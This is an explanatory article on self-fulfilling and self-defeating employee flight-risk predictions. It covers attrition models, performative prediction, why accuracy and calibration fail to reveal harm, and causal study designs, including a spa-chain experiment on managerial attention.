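# Self-fulfilling predictions about employees and what they show about prediction systems that change their own data

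## What is a self-fulfilling prediction about an employee?

A self-fulfilling prediction is one whose use makes the predicted outcome more likely. A rumour that a bank is about to fail, for example, can cause the bank to fail by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Some employers estimate each employee's chance of resigning within the next six or twelve months and give the estimate to a manager who controls the employee's pay, training and promotion. If the manager then treats the employee as someone who is already leaving, that treatment may well lead the employee to resign.

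Specialists call the estimate a flight-risk score and the program that produces it an attrition model. Attrition means employees leaving, whether they resign (voluntary attrition) or the employer dismisses them (involuntary attrition). The subject also matters outside personnel departments, because most machine prediction methods rest on the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect what it forecasts. That assumption can fail here because somebody reads the forecast and acts on it.

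### How an attrition model works

Scott Mondore, a consultant who builds models to predict which employees will leave, described the method in *How to Identify Your Company's Flight Risks*, published by the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an American professional body. The analyst compares everyone who left over the past twelve months with everyone who stayed and looks for differences between the two groups. Mondore's inputs include age, marital status, tenure, salary, performance reviews, absences and answers to staff surveys. In another SHRM article, Dave Zielinski adds time since the last promotion, commuting time and LinkedIn activity. The program then uses the pattern it found among past leavers to score each current employee.

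In *Machine Learning Applied to NHS Electronic Staff Records Identifies Key Areas* (2025), researchers at an English hospital trust and the University of Surrey predicted which staff would leave. They used the records of 8,753 people whom the trust employed between 2018 and 2024. For every 31 March, they noted what the trust knew about each person on that day and whether the person left in the following twelve months, which gave them 48,293 observations. They used 80 percent of the data to fit a model that combines many small decision trees, and tested it on the rest. Length of service mattered most, then age, then the distance between home and work, with the risk of leaving stepping up beyond five miles.

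The model's ranking accuracy, or AUC, was only 0.65. This means that when one leaver and one stayer are picked at random, the leaver has the higher score about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The researchers compared their model to those of car insurers, which can identify the kinds of driver who crash more often but are poor at predicting what any one driver will do.

In April 2019 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, claimed that the company could predict with 95 percent accuracy who would leave in the next six months, according to Arkansas Online's *IBM predicts who's about to quit* (2019). She also claimed that the tool had saved IBM $300 million by keeping staff, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's 'predictive attrition program' can identify employees about to quit*. The accuracy figure means little without knowing what share of staff leave anyway. If 5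 percent resign in six months, a program that predicts everyone will stay is 95 percent accurate but identifies no leavers. At the hospital trust, where about 11 percent left each year, the same prediction for a year would be 89 percent accurate. The savings are even harder to check, because they depend on how many people would have left had IBM done nothing. Helen Poitevin, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told SHRM that she doubted vendors who promise 90 percent accuracy or better, and that buyers should generally look for 70 or 80 percent.

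Employers differ a good deal over who sees an employee's score. *Here to stay or go?* (Speer, Dutta and colleagues, 2019), a guide to attrition modelling for practitioners, treats sharing the results as a separate part of the work. At Hewlett-Packard, most employees did not know that the company was scoring them, according to INFORMS (2013), a professional society for operations research. IBM's tool prompts managers about particular employees, as does a newer one at the Royal Berkshire NHS Foundation Trust, which employs around 7,500 staff. The trust's tool gives managers an early warning and shows the personnel department which factors drive an individual's risk, according to the University of Reading's *Tool predicting NHS staff resignations scoops top AI prize* (2026). By contrast, Culture Amp, a company that runs staff surveys, typically reports only on groups of 15 or more.

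### One flag, three responses

Maria, an invented example, is a laboratory technician with four years' service and a long commute. The model gives her a 30 percent chance of resigning within a year, and the personnel department passes the flag to her manager. For simplicity, we can assume the estimate is exactly right, meaning that she would have had a 30 percent chance of resigning if nobody had computed a score.

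The manager has one place on a training course and gives it to a colleague who seems more likely to be around next year. Maria concludes that her prospects are poor, and her chance of leaving rises to 45 percent, which makes the prediction self-fulfilling. If the manager instead offers her a pay rise and the chance falls to 15 percent, the prediction is self-defeating. If the manager has forty flags on the screen, doesn't know what to do about any of them, and treats Maria just as before, the prediction is inert and her chance of leaving stays at 30 percent.

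The chance that she leaves if her employer uses the score is *p*₁, and the chance that she leaves if nobody uses it is *p*₀. The prediction is self-fulfilling if *p*₁ > *p*₀, self-defeating if *p*₁ < *p*₀, and inert if the two are equal. *p*₀ describes a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the score, and nobody can observe it once her manager has acted. The definition concerns chances, so the flag on Maria is self-fulfilling even if she loses the training place and stays anyway, because it still made her more likely to leave.

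Employers pay for these scores because they hope to prevent the predicted outcomes, so they want the predictions to be self-defeating.

Robert K. Merton, the sociologist who coined the phrase, illustrated it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) with an imaginary bank that was sound until its depositors believed a rumour that it was insolvent. He pointed out that predictions about people become part of the situation those people face, unlike predictions about Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. His definition was narrower than the one above because it required the belief to be false at the start and then to evoke behaviour that makes it true. He worried about the "reign of error" that follows, in which the prophet cites the outcome as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he also described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents itself from coming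 true.

Merton's wording does not quite fit Maria's case, because her 30 percent was not false. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) allows the belief to be merely arbitrary, in the sense that a different belief would have produced a different outcome. It also adds a condition that at least some of the people involved must mistake the order of causes and suppose that the belief simply reflected the facts. Maria's manager would probably meet this condition. On reading her resignation letter, the manager will think that the model correctly predicted a resignation that was already coming. The model's accuracy cannot show whether this is true, because the records would look the same if the flag had caused the resignation. The comparison of *p*₁ with *p*₀ keeps Biggs's counterfactual but drops the condition about misunderstanding, because personnel files hardly ever record what a manager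 believed about causes.

### Three routes from score to outcome

The most obvious way a prediction can affect the outcome is by changing how the manager treats Maria. Training and pay are the visible part, but warmth, patience and the choice of who gets the interesting project may also matter. All of these can affect Maria even if she doesn't know that a score exists.

A prediction that an employee will leave can also fulfil itself if she learns of it. She may feel spied on, or start to wonder whether she should look for another job. A critic writing for HRZone, a site for personnel managers, argued that the attrition model can itself trigger the departure. The critic added that a strong performer could find out what the model responds to and pretend to be a flight risk to get a pay rise. Hewlett-Packard's secrecy would have mostly kept employees from learning their scores, but they can still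 find out by accident. George LaRocque, another analyst whom SHRM quotes, feared that untrained managers would confront people about their supposed plans to leave and so drive out some who would have stayed.

The remaining route is **through the data**, and it can affect people whom nobody has flagged. If Maria resigns, the employer's files will include another leaver with four years' service and a long commute. When the employer retrains the model, which means fitting it again on those files, people who resemble her will score a little higher. Her own score can change even without retraining. If a manager passes her over for promotion, her "time since last promotion", which is one of the inputs, gets longer.

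### When a model changes its own data

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Much of this shift has nothing to do with the model. At the English hospital trust, for example, departures dipped in 2019–2020 and then rose, which the researchers attributed to the pandemic. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term auto-induced distribution shift for changes that a model causes through its own outputs. The paper's example of ordinary shift is a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used in snow. If the same predictor warns drivers in time and they avoid the crash, the shift is auto-induced. The term applies whether the change is good or bad.

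Performative prediction is a broader term for any case in which using a model changes the outcomes or the population it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) reviewed 84 works on the subject in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. Like Krueger and colleagues, they distinguish two things that can change. Let *x* be what the records contain about a person and *y* be whether that person leaves.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in *P*(*x*), the mix of people in the workforce.
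- **Concept shift** is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the chance that a person with a given record leaves.

The hospital study suggests recruiting more people who live nearby. If the trust did so, it would employ fewer long-distance commuters, but a commuter of a given age, grade and so on could be just as likely to quit as before, so *P*(*x*) would change but *P*(*y* | *x*) might not. If the trust instead paid its current commuters' travel costs and more of them stayed, the recorded characteristics of the workforce would be the same, but *P*(*y* | *x*) would change because the link between distance and leaving would be weaker.

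Maria's lost training place shows that one act can fall under both headings. In the year she is flagged, the manager acts after the model has read her record, so the harm shows up as a higher chance of leaving for people with records like hers. A year later, her record itself looks different if the files have a column for training received. The higher chance of leaving is what makes the score self-fulfilling, and an employer that monitors only the make-up of its workforce would miss it.

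### What employers do with the scores, and what practitioners fear

HR.com (2025) surveyed 201 personnel professionals, most of them in the United States, between August and October 2025 for *State of People Analytics 2025-26*. Only 17 percent (about 34 respondents) said that their organisation used AI to predict workforce outcomes such as attrition or performance, while 37 percent said that it often or always used some kind of analysis to forecast staffing needs or risks. 31 percent rated their organisation good or very good at measuring the impact of what it did with its analyses. So most of the employers surveyed would struggle to say whether their responses to a forecast had helped, done harm or made no difference.

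Managers may often fail to act on predictions that employees will leave. In UNLEASH's *Ask The Analyst* (2026), a trade publication column, Michael Rochelle of the research firm Brandon Hall Group describes a "list trap" in which the model lists more and more names, managers get little guidance, and nobody acts. The column's other advice is mostly about setting priorities. Rebecca Wettemann of the firm Valoir wants employers to rank flagged employees by what their departure would cost the business, and to match the number of flags to the time and money available for measures such as counter-offers. IBM was already doing something similar in 2019. Its head of personnel told SHRM that the company urged managers to step in for high-potential workers and those with scarce skills, but not necessarily for everyone else.

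Triage makes it harder to tell whether a score is self-fulfilling. A company may respond to the same 30 percent score by giving a pay rise to an engineer with rare skills and treating a clerk coldly. If the engineer becomes less likely to resign and the clerk more likely, the two effects could cancel out in the overall resignation rate, and a company that looked only at that rate could conclude that the score had no effect. Cheney Hamilton of Bloor Research asserts in the same column, without citing a study, that even employees whom a company persuades to stay tend to leave within six to twelve months. If she is right, a retention offer might prevent a resignation forecast within six months but not one forecast within eighteen months.

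The fears are mostly about how managers will react. "A manager can never un-know that information or un-see it," Poitevin told SHRM, and she wondered whether the flag would influence every later decision about the person. Ben Eubanks, an analyst at Lighthouse Research and Advisory, worried that managers would stop offering courses to flagged staff, although chances to grow do much to keep people loyal. In SHRM's other article, Mondore's list of unwanted reactions includes resentment, cuts to professional development and attempts to fire the person, which could push people out, but also lavish pay and perks, which could keep them. Firing someone does not fulfil a forecast that they will resign, but it may still be counted as if it did. The hospital researchers removed redundancies and deaths from their records but do not list dismissals among the exclusions, and if departures are counted that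 way, a sacking would be scored as a correct prediction.

For these reasons, several of the practitioners would give managers only group figures. Otter (2021), writing in UNLEASH, went further and told regulators to clamp down on tools that claim to predict what individual employees will do. All of this is opinion based on experience. It makes self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions both plausible, to about the same degree, but doesn't measure how often either happens.

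### What would count as direct evidence

In the cleanest test, an employer computes real flight-risk scores for all employees, shows them to a randomly chosen half of its managers and hides them from the rest. After a year, it compares resignation rates between the two groups for employees with the same score. Nobody can observe both *p*₁ and *p*₀ for Maria, but this comparison would show the average gap between them. Randomising by manager is better than randomising by employee, because a manager who sees scores for only half a team may treat the other half as safe. Showing another group of employees their own scores would separate the effect of the employee's knowledge from that of the manager's behaviour.

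Studies of this kind are scarce, so most of the evidence is indirect. Biggs regards randomly manipulating beliefs as the strongest proof that a prophecy can fulfil itself, and thinks such experiments, if anything, understate the effect, because people who suspect a trick respond less. Experiments that randomly give supervisors false expectations about their workers therefore show that a manager's behaviour can make a prediction come true, but not how managers respond to a percentage on a dashboard. Personnel records can help where an employer sorts people by a cut-off, because those just above and just below it differ in little except the label, but the label is usually a performance rating that a person gave, often with money attached. Studies that follow people over time and adjust statistically for how they differed at the start are more indirect still. The weakest evidence is the kind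 a vendor is most likely to offer, that employees with high scores later left more often than employees with low ones, because a good forecast would show the same pattern even if nobody had read it.

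## How can a self-fulfilling score be told from an accurate one?

High accuracy fits both a good forecast and a self-fulfilling one, and routine monitoring for lost accuracy will not reliably catch a harmful score. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved that a model can look more accurate because of the harm it causes. They studied prediction in medicine, where doctors use predicted survival to decide whom to treat.

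Their example is an imaginary hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only the patients a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping, and they die sooner. The model had already predicted early deaths for them, so it is now better at distinguishing patients who survive from those who don't.

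### When harm improves the accuracy

In the formal version, a model *f* turns a person's record *x* into a probability, and the new policy is to treat only people with *f*(*x*) above a cut-off λ. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high under this policy as under the old one, and harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy.

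Their use of "self-fulfilling" differs slightly from *p*₁ > *p*₀. A score that every manager ignores is inert, but it meets their definition because it leaves the AUC unchanged. Their term describes the model's measured accuracy rather than what happened to people, so they need a separate definition of harm.

The same thing can happen at work. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff and uses a model that flags half of them as likely to quit. At first everyone gets training, and within a year 20 percent of the flagged staff and 10 percent of the rest quit. The employer then decides that training people who are about to leave wastes money, and stops training the flagged staff. Their quit rate rises to 30 percent, while the others keep their training and quit at the same rate as before.

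A score with only two values, flagged and not flagged, has a simple AUC, which van Amsterdam and colleagues derive in an appendix to the 2023 preprint of their paper. It is the average of the sensitivity (the share of leavers whom the model flagged) and the specificity (the share of stayers whom it did not flag):

AUC = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

Before the change, the model flagged 100 of the 150 leavers and left 450 of the 850 stayers unflagged, so the AUC was the average of 0.667 and 0.529, or about 0.60. Afterwards, it flagged 150 of the 200 leavers and left 450 of the 800 stayers unflagged, which gives an AUC of about 0.66. Fifty more people left, but an analyst who looks only at the AUC will conclude the model has improved.

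Now suppose nobody gets help at first, and the quit rates are again 20 percent for flagged staff and 10 percent for the rest. The employer then offers the flagged staff help, perhaps a pay review or a shorter week, and their quit rate falls to 12 percent, which prevents 40 resignations. But only 60 of the 110 people who still leave were flagged, so the AUC falls to about 0.53, barely better than guessing. A personnel department that judged the tool by its accuracy might well cancel the contract.

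| Situation | Flagged staff who quit | Other staff who quit | Total | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point in both examples | 100 | 50 | 150 | 0.667 | 0.529 | 0.60 |
| Employer withdraws training from the flagged | 150 | 50 | 200 | 0.750 | 0.563 | 0.66 |
| Employer gives help to the flagged | 60 | 50 | 110 | 0.545 | 0.506 | 0.53 |

The AUC rises when flagged staff become more likely to quit and falls when they become less likely to, because it depends on the gap between the quit rates of flagged and unflagged staff. The wider that gap, the better the model separates leavers from stayers.

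### The theorem and its table of cases

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' main theorem is that a sizeable class of models both harm a group and keep or improve their AUC. They also prove that the AUC cannot fall if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in every group, and that using the model does harm exactly when it takes treatment away from a group that was benefiting or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. Both conditions hold in the training example, because the predicted outcome is staying, training helps everyone to stay, and the employer reserves training for employees it expects to stay.

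Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on the old data, so a vendor's claim of 95 percent accuracy would offer no protection, even if true. The problem can also occur without extreme numbers. When van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of plausible treatment effects, they found harmful models whose AUC stayed level or rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

They also list what a change in the AUC implies in each situation. Translated from patients to employees, and with "help" standing for training, pay or anything else that the employer can give or withhold, their eight cases are these:

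| Who got help before the score | Who gets help now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only staff not flagged | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Nobody | Only staff not flagged | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everyone | Only flagged staff | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Only flagged staff | Harmful | Beneficial |

A rising AUC means that more flagged staff are quitting if the employer has changed how it treats them, or that fewer of the other staff are quitting if it has changed how it treats everyone else instead. Some cells in the table require help that backfires. In the bottom row, for instance, the AUC can rise only if the help makes flagged staff more likely to quit, as an awkward conversation about their loyalty might.

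The proofs depend on assumptions that few workplaces meet. The old policy must have treated everyone alike, the new one must treat the two groups differently, and the mix of people must stay the same. The proofs also assume that the record contains a single yes-or-no feature and that the treatment is all or nothing. Real managers were probably giving more training to the people they expected to keep long before they had a score, and a workforce changes as people leave and join. The table also gives the wrong answer if something else has changed the quit rates. For example, if a rival laboratory opened nearby and hired the flagged technicians, the AUC would rise even if the score had no effect on who quit.

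Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table only as a way to work out whether a model did harm after someone deployed it without a proper evaluation. The narrow assumptions matter less for the general argument, because one realistic counterexample is enough to show that high accuracy in use cannot prove a score is harmless.

### Does calibration do better?

Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates, does better than the AUC in both examples. Suppose the model gave each flagged employee a 20 percent chance of quitting and everyone else 10 percent, and these rates were accurate at the start. If the employer then withdraws training, 30 percent of the flagged employees quit. If it offers help instead, 12 percent quit. The observed rate is above the predicted 20 percent when the employer's response increases quitting and below it when the response reduces quitting.

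Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated once people act on it, then for every group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. They conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions. If a vendor reports that last year's score is still perfectly calibrated, the employer should therefore ask whether the score was useful, since the proof suggests that using it did not change anybody's chance of leaving.

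This check has limits too. The proof covers two groups with two different scores, but a real model gives the same score to many different people. If the score leads a company to keep some of them and drive out others, the errors can cancel and the model will still look calibrated. A hiring boom elsewhere can also push quits above the forecast even if no manager has seen the scores.

The bigger difficulty is that the check needs a model calibrated on data from before anyone used it. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that one can always efficiently find a predictor that is calibrated on the data it influences. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them.

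Good calibration after deployment guarantees little, as an extreme case shows. In a workplace where every forecast came true, 10 percent of the people given a score of 10 percent would quit. A model that scored everyone at 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated, because half would quit, but the employer could not use it to predict which half. A model that scored everyone at zero would also be calibrated, and it would never be wrong, because nobody would quit. Although the two models would lead to very different workplaces, an analyst who had only the records from after deployment would find no fault with the calibration of either. Repeated retraining can also bring a model into agreement with outcomes it has influenced. Choosing between the two models by their accuracy in use would favour the one that scores everyone at zero, but only because people are easier to predict when nobody quits.

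Calibration can show that something changed after deployment, provided the employer kept the original model and its forecasts, but not that the score caused the change.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Unlike checking the score's accuracy, comparing resignations before and after the employer introduced it measures the right outcome, but other things change at the same time. If the English hospital trust had introduced a flight-risk score in the spring of 2020, the rise in departures that researchers attribute to the pandemic would have looked like an effect of the score.

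A new score also usually comes with other changes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of a 2011 Kentucky bail law. The law directed judges to give more weight to a risk score, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a cash bond unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. Judges became more lenient overall. Because the greater weight on the score and the duty to give reasons began together, comparing the periods before and after the law cannot separate their effects. A company creates the same problem when it launches a flight-risk tool together with a retention budget and a training day for managers.

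Comparing sites that adopt the tool with sites that don't can remove trends that affect both. But this assumes that the two sets of sites would have followed parallel trends without the tool, and companies may well adopt such tools first where staff are already leaving. Liu and colleagues warn that these methods are particularly sensitive to their assumptions because they involve no randomization.

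Comparing flagged with unflagged staff in the same period is even worse, because a classifier is meant to sort people into groups that differ, as Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) point out in *Actions Have Consequences*.

### Showing or hiding the score at random

Randomisation breaks the link between a person's record and whether anyone acts on the score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a courtroom in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Court staff calculated risk scores for everyone who came before a judge for a first hearing after arrest. They gave the judge a printout of the scores and a recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

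In the first 1,891 cases, the scores made little overall difference. The judge released people on a signed promise to return in 705 of 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of 948 cases with it. About 29 percent of arrestees in the first group and 30 percent in the second later failed to appear in court. These data are preliminary and cover only the first year of a longer experiment. Seeing the scores in half the cases may have influenced how the judge thought about the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

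In the trial, people with higher scores got harsher decisions *even when the judge had not seen the scores*, presumably because the judge was weighing many of the same facts. A correlation in personnel records between high flight-risk scores and a lack of training could arise in the same way. For example, Maria's manager may have noticed her long commute years before the model used it to score her.

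Randomised trials of predictive tools outside the courts have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen job-centre caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for the unemployed, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, an advising scheme built on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but the trial measured the combined effect of the predictions and the advice. To measure the effect of the score alone, an employer would have to offer the same help to managers who cannot see the score.

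The price of randomisation is mostly sample size. In the method of Gower-Winter and Krempl, the experimenter assigns the predictions themselves by coin toss and tests whether outcomes differ between people with different labels. They estimate how many people each group needs. If *a* and *b* are the quit rates in the two groups, then at the usual 5 percent significance level

*n* = 3.84 × [2(*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *b*)²] / [2(*a* − *b*)²]

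For quit rates of 20 and 30 percent, *n* is about 144. For 20 and 22 percent it is nearly 3,200, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A trial of either size would miss a real effect about half the time, because the formula gives the size at which an average result only just reaches significance. To detect the effect four times in five, the experimenter needs roughly twice as many people. For the two-point difference that means about 13,000 flagged employees in all, far more than the staff of the Royal Berkshire trust. Randomising by manager raises the number again, because people who share a manager tend to stay or go for the same reasons.

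Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the available sample. They suggest that where effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless some other method can detect the effects. That seems too strict for a tool that only prompts a manager to have a conversation, but it is a fair challenge to vendors who advertise savings that their customers cannot measure. Gower-Winter and Krempl's test can also miss effects that run in opposite directions for different people, so a null result doesn't prove that the score has no effect.

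Coin-toss labels raise an ethical problem that the Wisconsin trial avoided. They would require an employer to tell managers that randomly chosen people are likely to quit, and some of those people might lose a promotion as a result. Hiding real scores from some managers involves no false statement. It also answers the more practical question of how the employer's real scores affect the people who get them.

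A trial tests only one model, however, and employers update their models. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use an old trial to put upper and lower limits on the effect of a new model, since nobody can run a new trial for every update. The method assumes that a prediction does not influence the thing it predicts. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, because the software's report doesn't change whether a patient has pneumonia. The assumption fails for resignations, because the question is whether the score influences them. Users may also follow a more accurate model more readily, so an improved flight-risk score could have a larger effect, good or bad, than the version in the trial.

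Even a perfect trial detects only changes in the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change what happens, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. An employee who would have left in June for a better job may instead leave in March because her manager began excluding her after seeing her score. She counts as one leaver that year either way, so *p*₁ equals *p*₀, but the employer will draw the wrong conclusion about why people like her leave.

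### What stored scores can reveal

Most employers will never run a trial, but many could keep a file of every score, the record behind it, and whether the person left. In Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, the question is when such a file is enough. The quantity they want is

E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)]

which is the expected outcome *Y* for a person with record *x* if somebody sets the prediction to *ŷ* by hand instead of letting the model compute it. With this, an employer could work out what would have happened to Maria had her score been 10 percent instead of 30.

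In general, the file alone is not enough to tell a self-fulfilling score from an accurate one. An ordinary model is deterministic, so everyone with Maria's record gets 30 percent and nobody with her record gets 10. If 30 percent of these people quit, those who left might have done so anyway, or only 20 percent would have quit and the score caused the rest to leave. Both explanations fit the file equally well, and more data of the same kind will not help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the score's effect cannot be recovered in this case, and give three conditions under which it can.

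Randomness in the scores is the most dependable way to tell a self-fulfilling score from an accurate one. If the software adds a little noise to each score, as some systems do to protect privacy, people with identical records get different scores and the analyst can compare their outcomes. The comparison covers only scores that the noise could have produced, so a small amount of noise supports conclusions only about small changes to the model.

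A cut-off allows a similar comparison without any noise. If the software flags everyone who scores 25 percent or above, a jump in resignations at the cut-off is probably due to the flag, unless the cut-off also triggers something else, such as a bonus. This comparison, called a regression discontinuity, measures the flag's effect only near the cut-off. To extend the result to somebody at 60 percent, the analyst must assume that the effects of the record and the prediction are additive.

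The remaining condition is that the model must be more complicated than the true relationship between the record and the outcome, and the effects must again be additive. Suppose the chance of quitting rises in a straight line with commuting distance, while the model's score follows a curve. If actual resignations also follow a curve, the bend must come from the score. But the analyst has to know that the true relationship is straight. At the English hospital trust, the true relationship had a step in it, so an analyst who assumed a straight line could mistake an ordinary dislike of long journeys for the influence of the software.

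Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census records with simulated effects. A second model that took the stored predictions as an input could forecast outcomes under a new scoring system when one of the conditions held. When none did, including the predictions made the forecasts worse. Keeping the scores is therefore necessary, but there must also be some source of variation in them.

The analysis also assumes that one person's score doesn't affect anybody else, which is often false in workplaces. When Maria loses her training place, a colleague gets it. If Maria becomes more likely to quit and the colleague less likely, comparing the two exaggerates the harm to Maria, and the total number of resignations may not change. Comparing whole teams or departments avoids much of this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

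### A ranking of designs

How much a study can show about flight-risk scores depends on how well it isolates the effect of a prediction and how closely that prediction resembles a real score. The common designs rank roughly as follows on how well they isolate that effect.

1. Trials that show real scores to randomly chosen managers and hide them from others.
2. Experiments that give managers invented expectations at random. They are as good on cause and effect, but further from a real score.
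3. Comparisons just above and below a cut-off. They can be nearly as convincing for people close to the line, and a cut-off study of a real score may be more useful to an employer than an experiment with invented expectations.
4. Staged introductions, in which some sites get the score before others.
5. Studies that follow employees over time and adjust for recorded differences. A manager's private impressions, which no file contains, can produce the whole result.
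6. Before-and-after comparisons at a single employer.
7. Reports of the score's accuracy in use, which on their own are not evidence either way.

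## What happens when managers' attention is directed to likely leavers?

Only one large workplace experiment has compared having managers talk to the unhappiest workers with having them talk to workers picked at random. Talking to the unhappiest workers reduced quitting less, but the difference could easily be due to chance. There is no sign that either kind of conversation made people more likely to quit.

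The experiment did not use flight-risk scores. A limited search found no workplace trials that showed real scores to some managers and hid them from others, or that aimed retention offers at predicted leavers. *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017) noted that nobody seemed to have tested retention policies based on such predictions, and proposed doing so by varying the inputs to a model rather than the treatment of employees. An employer such as IBM might have run a proper trial privately. The published evidence comes from experiments that each include some elements of such a trial: a list of names, a manager looking for likely leavers, or a forecast on a screen.

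### The spa-chain experiment

For *Managerial Attention, Employee Attrition, and Productivity* (2021), Wu and Liu worked with a multinational spa chain that had 157 stores and over 10,000 workers in China. About 13 percent of the workers left each month, nearly all by resigning. More than half of new hires quit within three months.

From April to September 2019, middle managers in two-thirds of the stores received a weekly list of names and had to talk privately with each person on it for 15 to 20 minutes. They could choose from suggested questions about family, hobbies and work, and their training stressed that the purpose was to offer support, not to check on performance. They held 22,822 of these conversations, over 99 percent of those assigned.

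In the "directed" stores, the researchers filled the lists with the workers who scored lowest in the previous week's staff survey, which asked a question every one to three days about job satisfaction, managers, stress or mental health. In the "random" stores, a random number generator picked the names. Both lists covered about a quarter of the workers each week, and no worker was to have more than two conversations a month. The remaining stores were a control group and carried on as before.

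The survey score was a crude measure of flight risk. Workers who scored one point higher were 1.4 percentage points less likely to leave that month.

These are the main results in the 2021 draft, all relative to the control stores:

| Outcome | Random lists | Directed lists |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly attrition, allowing for earlier differences between stores | Down 1.8 points (13.9%) | Down 1.0 point (7.9%), not significant |
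| Monthly attrition, using the six months of the trial only | Down 1.6 points (12.3%) | Down 0.8 points (6.2%), not significant |
| Store revenue | Up 6.6% | No change |
| Job satisfaction | Up 0.10 standard deviations | Up 0.19 |
| Workers' opinion of their manager | Up 0.22 standard deviations | Up 0.14 |
| Mental health | No change | Up 0.13 standard deviations |

The draft estimates the combined effect of both kinds of conversation at 1.4 points. A later version of the paper, with Huayu Xu as a third author, raises that estimate to 1.7 points, or 13 percent of the starting rate, and still finds that random lists did better.

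The draft never tests whether random lists beat directed ones. It reports that the effect of random lists is statistically significant and the effect of directed lists isn't, but that doesn't show that the two effects differ. The gap between them is about 0.8 points, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that this is about as large as the gap's standard error. A gap of that size would often turn up by chance even if both kinds of list worked equally well. The 95 percent confidence interval for directed lists runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so the trial can't rule out either a large benefit or some harm.

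The revenue result is also odd. Wu and Liu attribute it to lower turnover costs, but saving on recruitment and training would raise profit, not revenue, and neither customer numbers nor individual workers' sales went up. One manager said that before the trial the store had sometimes lacked the staff to serve everyone. Better staffing could explain the higher revenue, but it should also have increased customer numbers.

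The researchers registered the trial on 5 June 2019, two months after the conversations began, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Managerial Attention, Attrition, and Employee Productivity* (2019). The public entry contains no prediction about which kind of list would do better, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers predicted the result.

### Do workers read their managers' motives?

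Wu and Liu's explanation is that workers judge a manager by whom she chooses to talk to. If she talks only to people who are unhappy, workers suspect that she is worried about her team's results, on which her pay depends. They conclude that she cares about them if she also talks to people who are content.

In the formal model, a manager is either altruistic or selfish. A worker *i* who gets the manager's attention and stays in the job receives

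*U*ᵢ = *U*₀ + *μ*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ + *βp*) − ½*a*ᵢ²

where *U*₀ is the basic value of the job, *a*ᵢ is the worker's extra effort, *μ*ᵢ is the worker's room for improvement, *p* is the worker's belief that the manager is altruistic, and *β* is how much that belief matters. The worker quits if another job offers more than *U*ᵢ. Selfish managers dislike making small talk with people who are doing fine, so they approach only those who are struggling, while altruistic managers pick people at random.

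Suppose, as in the draft's numerical example, that workers start with a 30 percent belief that their manager is altruistic, and that a fifth of them are struggling. A struggling worker whose manager comes to talk should lower that belief to

*p* = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

because a selfish manager was much more likely to come. A worker who is doing well should raise it to 1, because no selfish manager would have bothered. With the draft's other numbers, staying is then worth 0.42 above *U*₀ to the worker who is doing well and only 0.14 to the one who is struggling, even though the struggling worker has more room for improvement. Directed attention still reduces quitting in this model, only by less. The theory therefore predicts a weaker self-defeating effect, not a self-fulfilling one.

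To test the idea, Wu and Liu surveyed 4,031 workers in April 2020. They asked one group why a manager might talk to them when they were "down or unproductive", and the other why a manager might talk to them at random. In the first group, about 47 percent thought the manager would genuinely care about them, and 27 percent thought she would care about her own productivity. In the second group, the figures were 55 and 18 percent. This fits the theory, but the question was hypothetical, and the words "or unproductive" could easily have led the first group to think about output, whereas the researchers had picked people in the trial for their mood.

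Forty workers gave mixed accounts in interviews. One in the directed group said people cared about her and her colleagues only because of performance, while another worker felt honoured to get the manager's attention whatever the reason.

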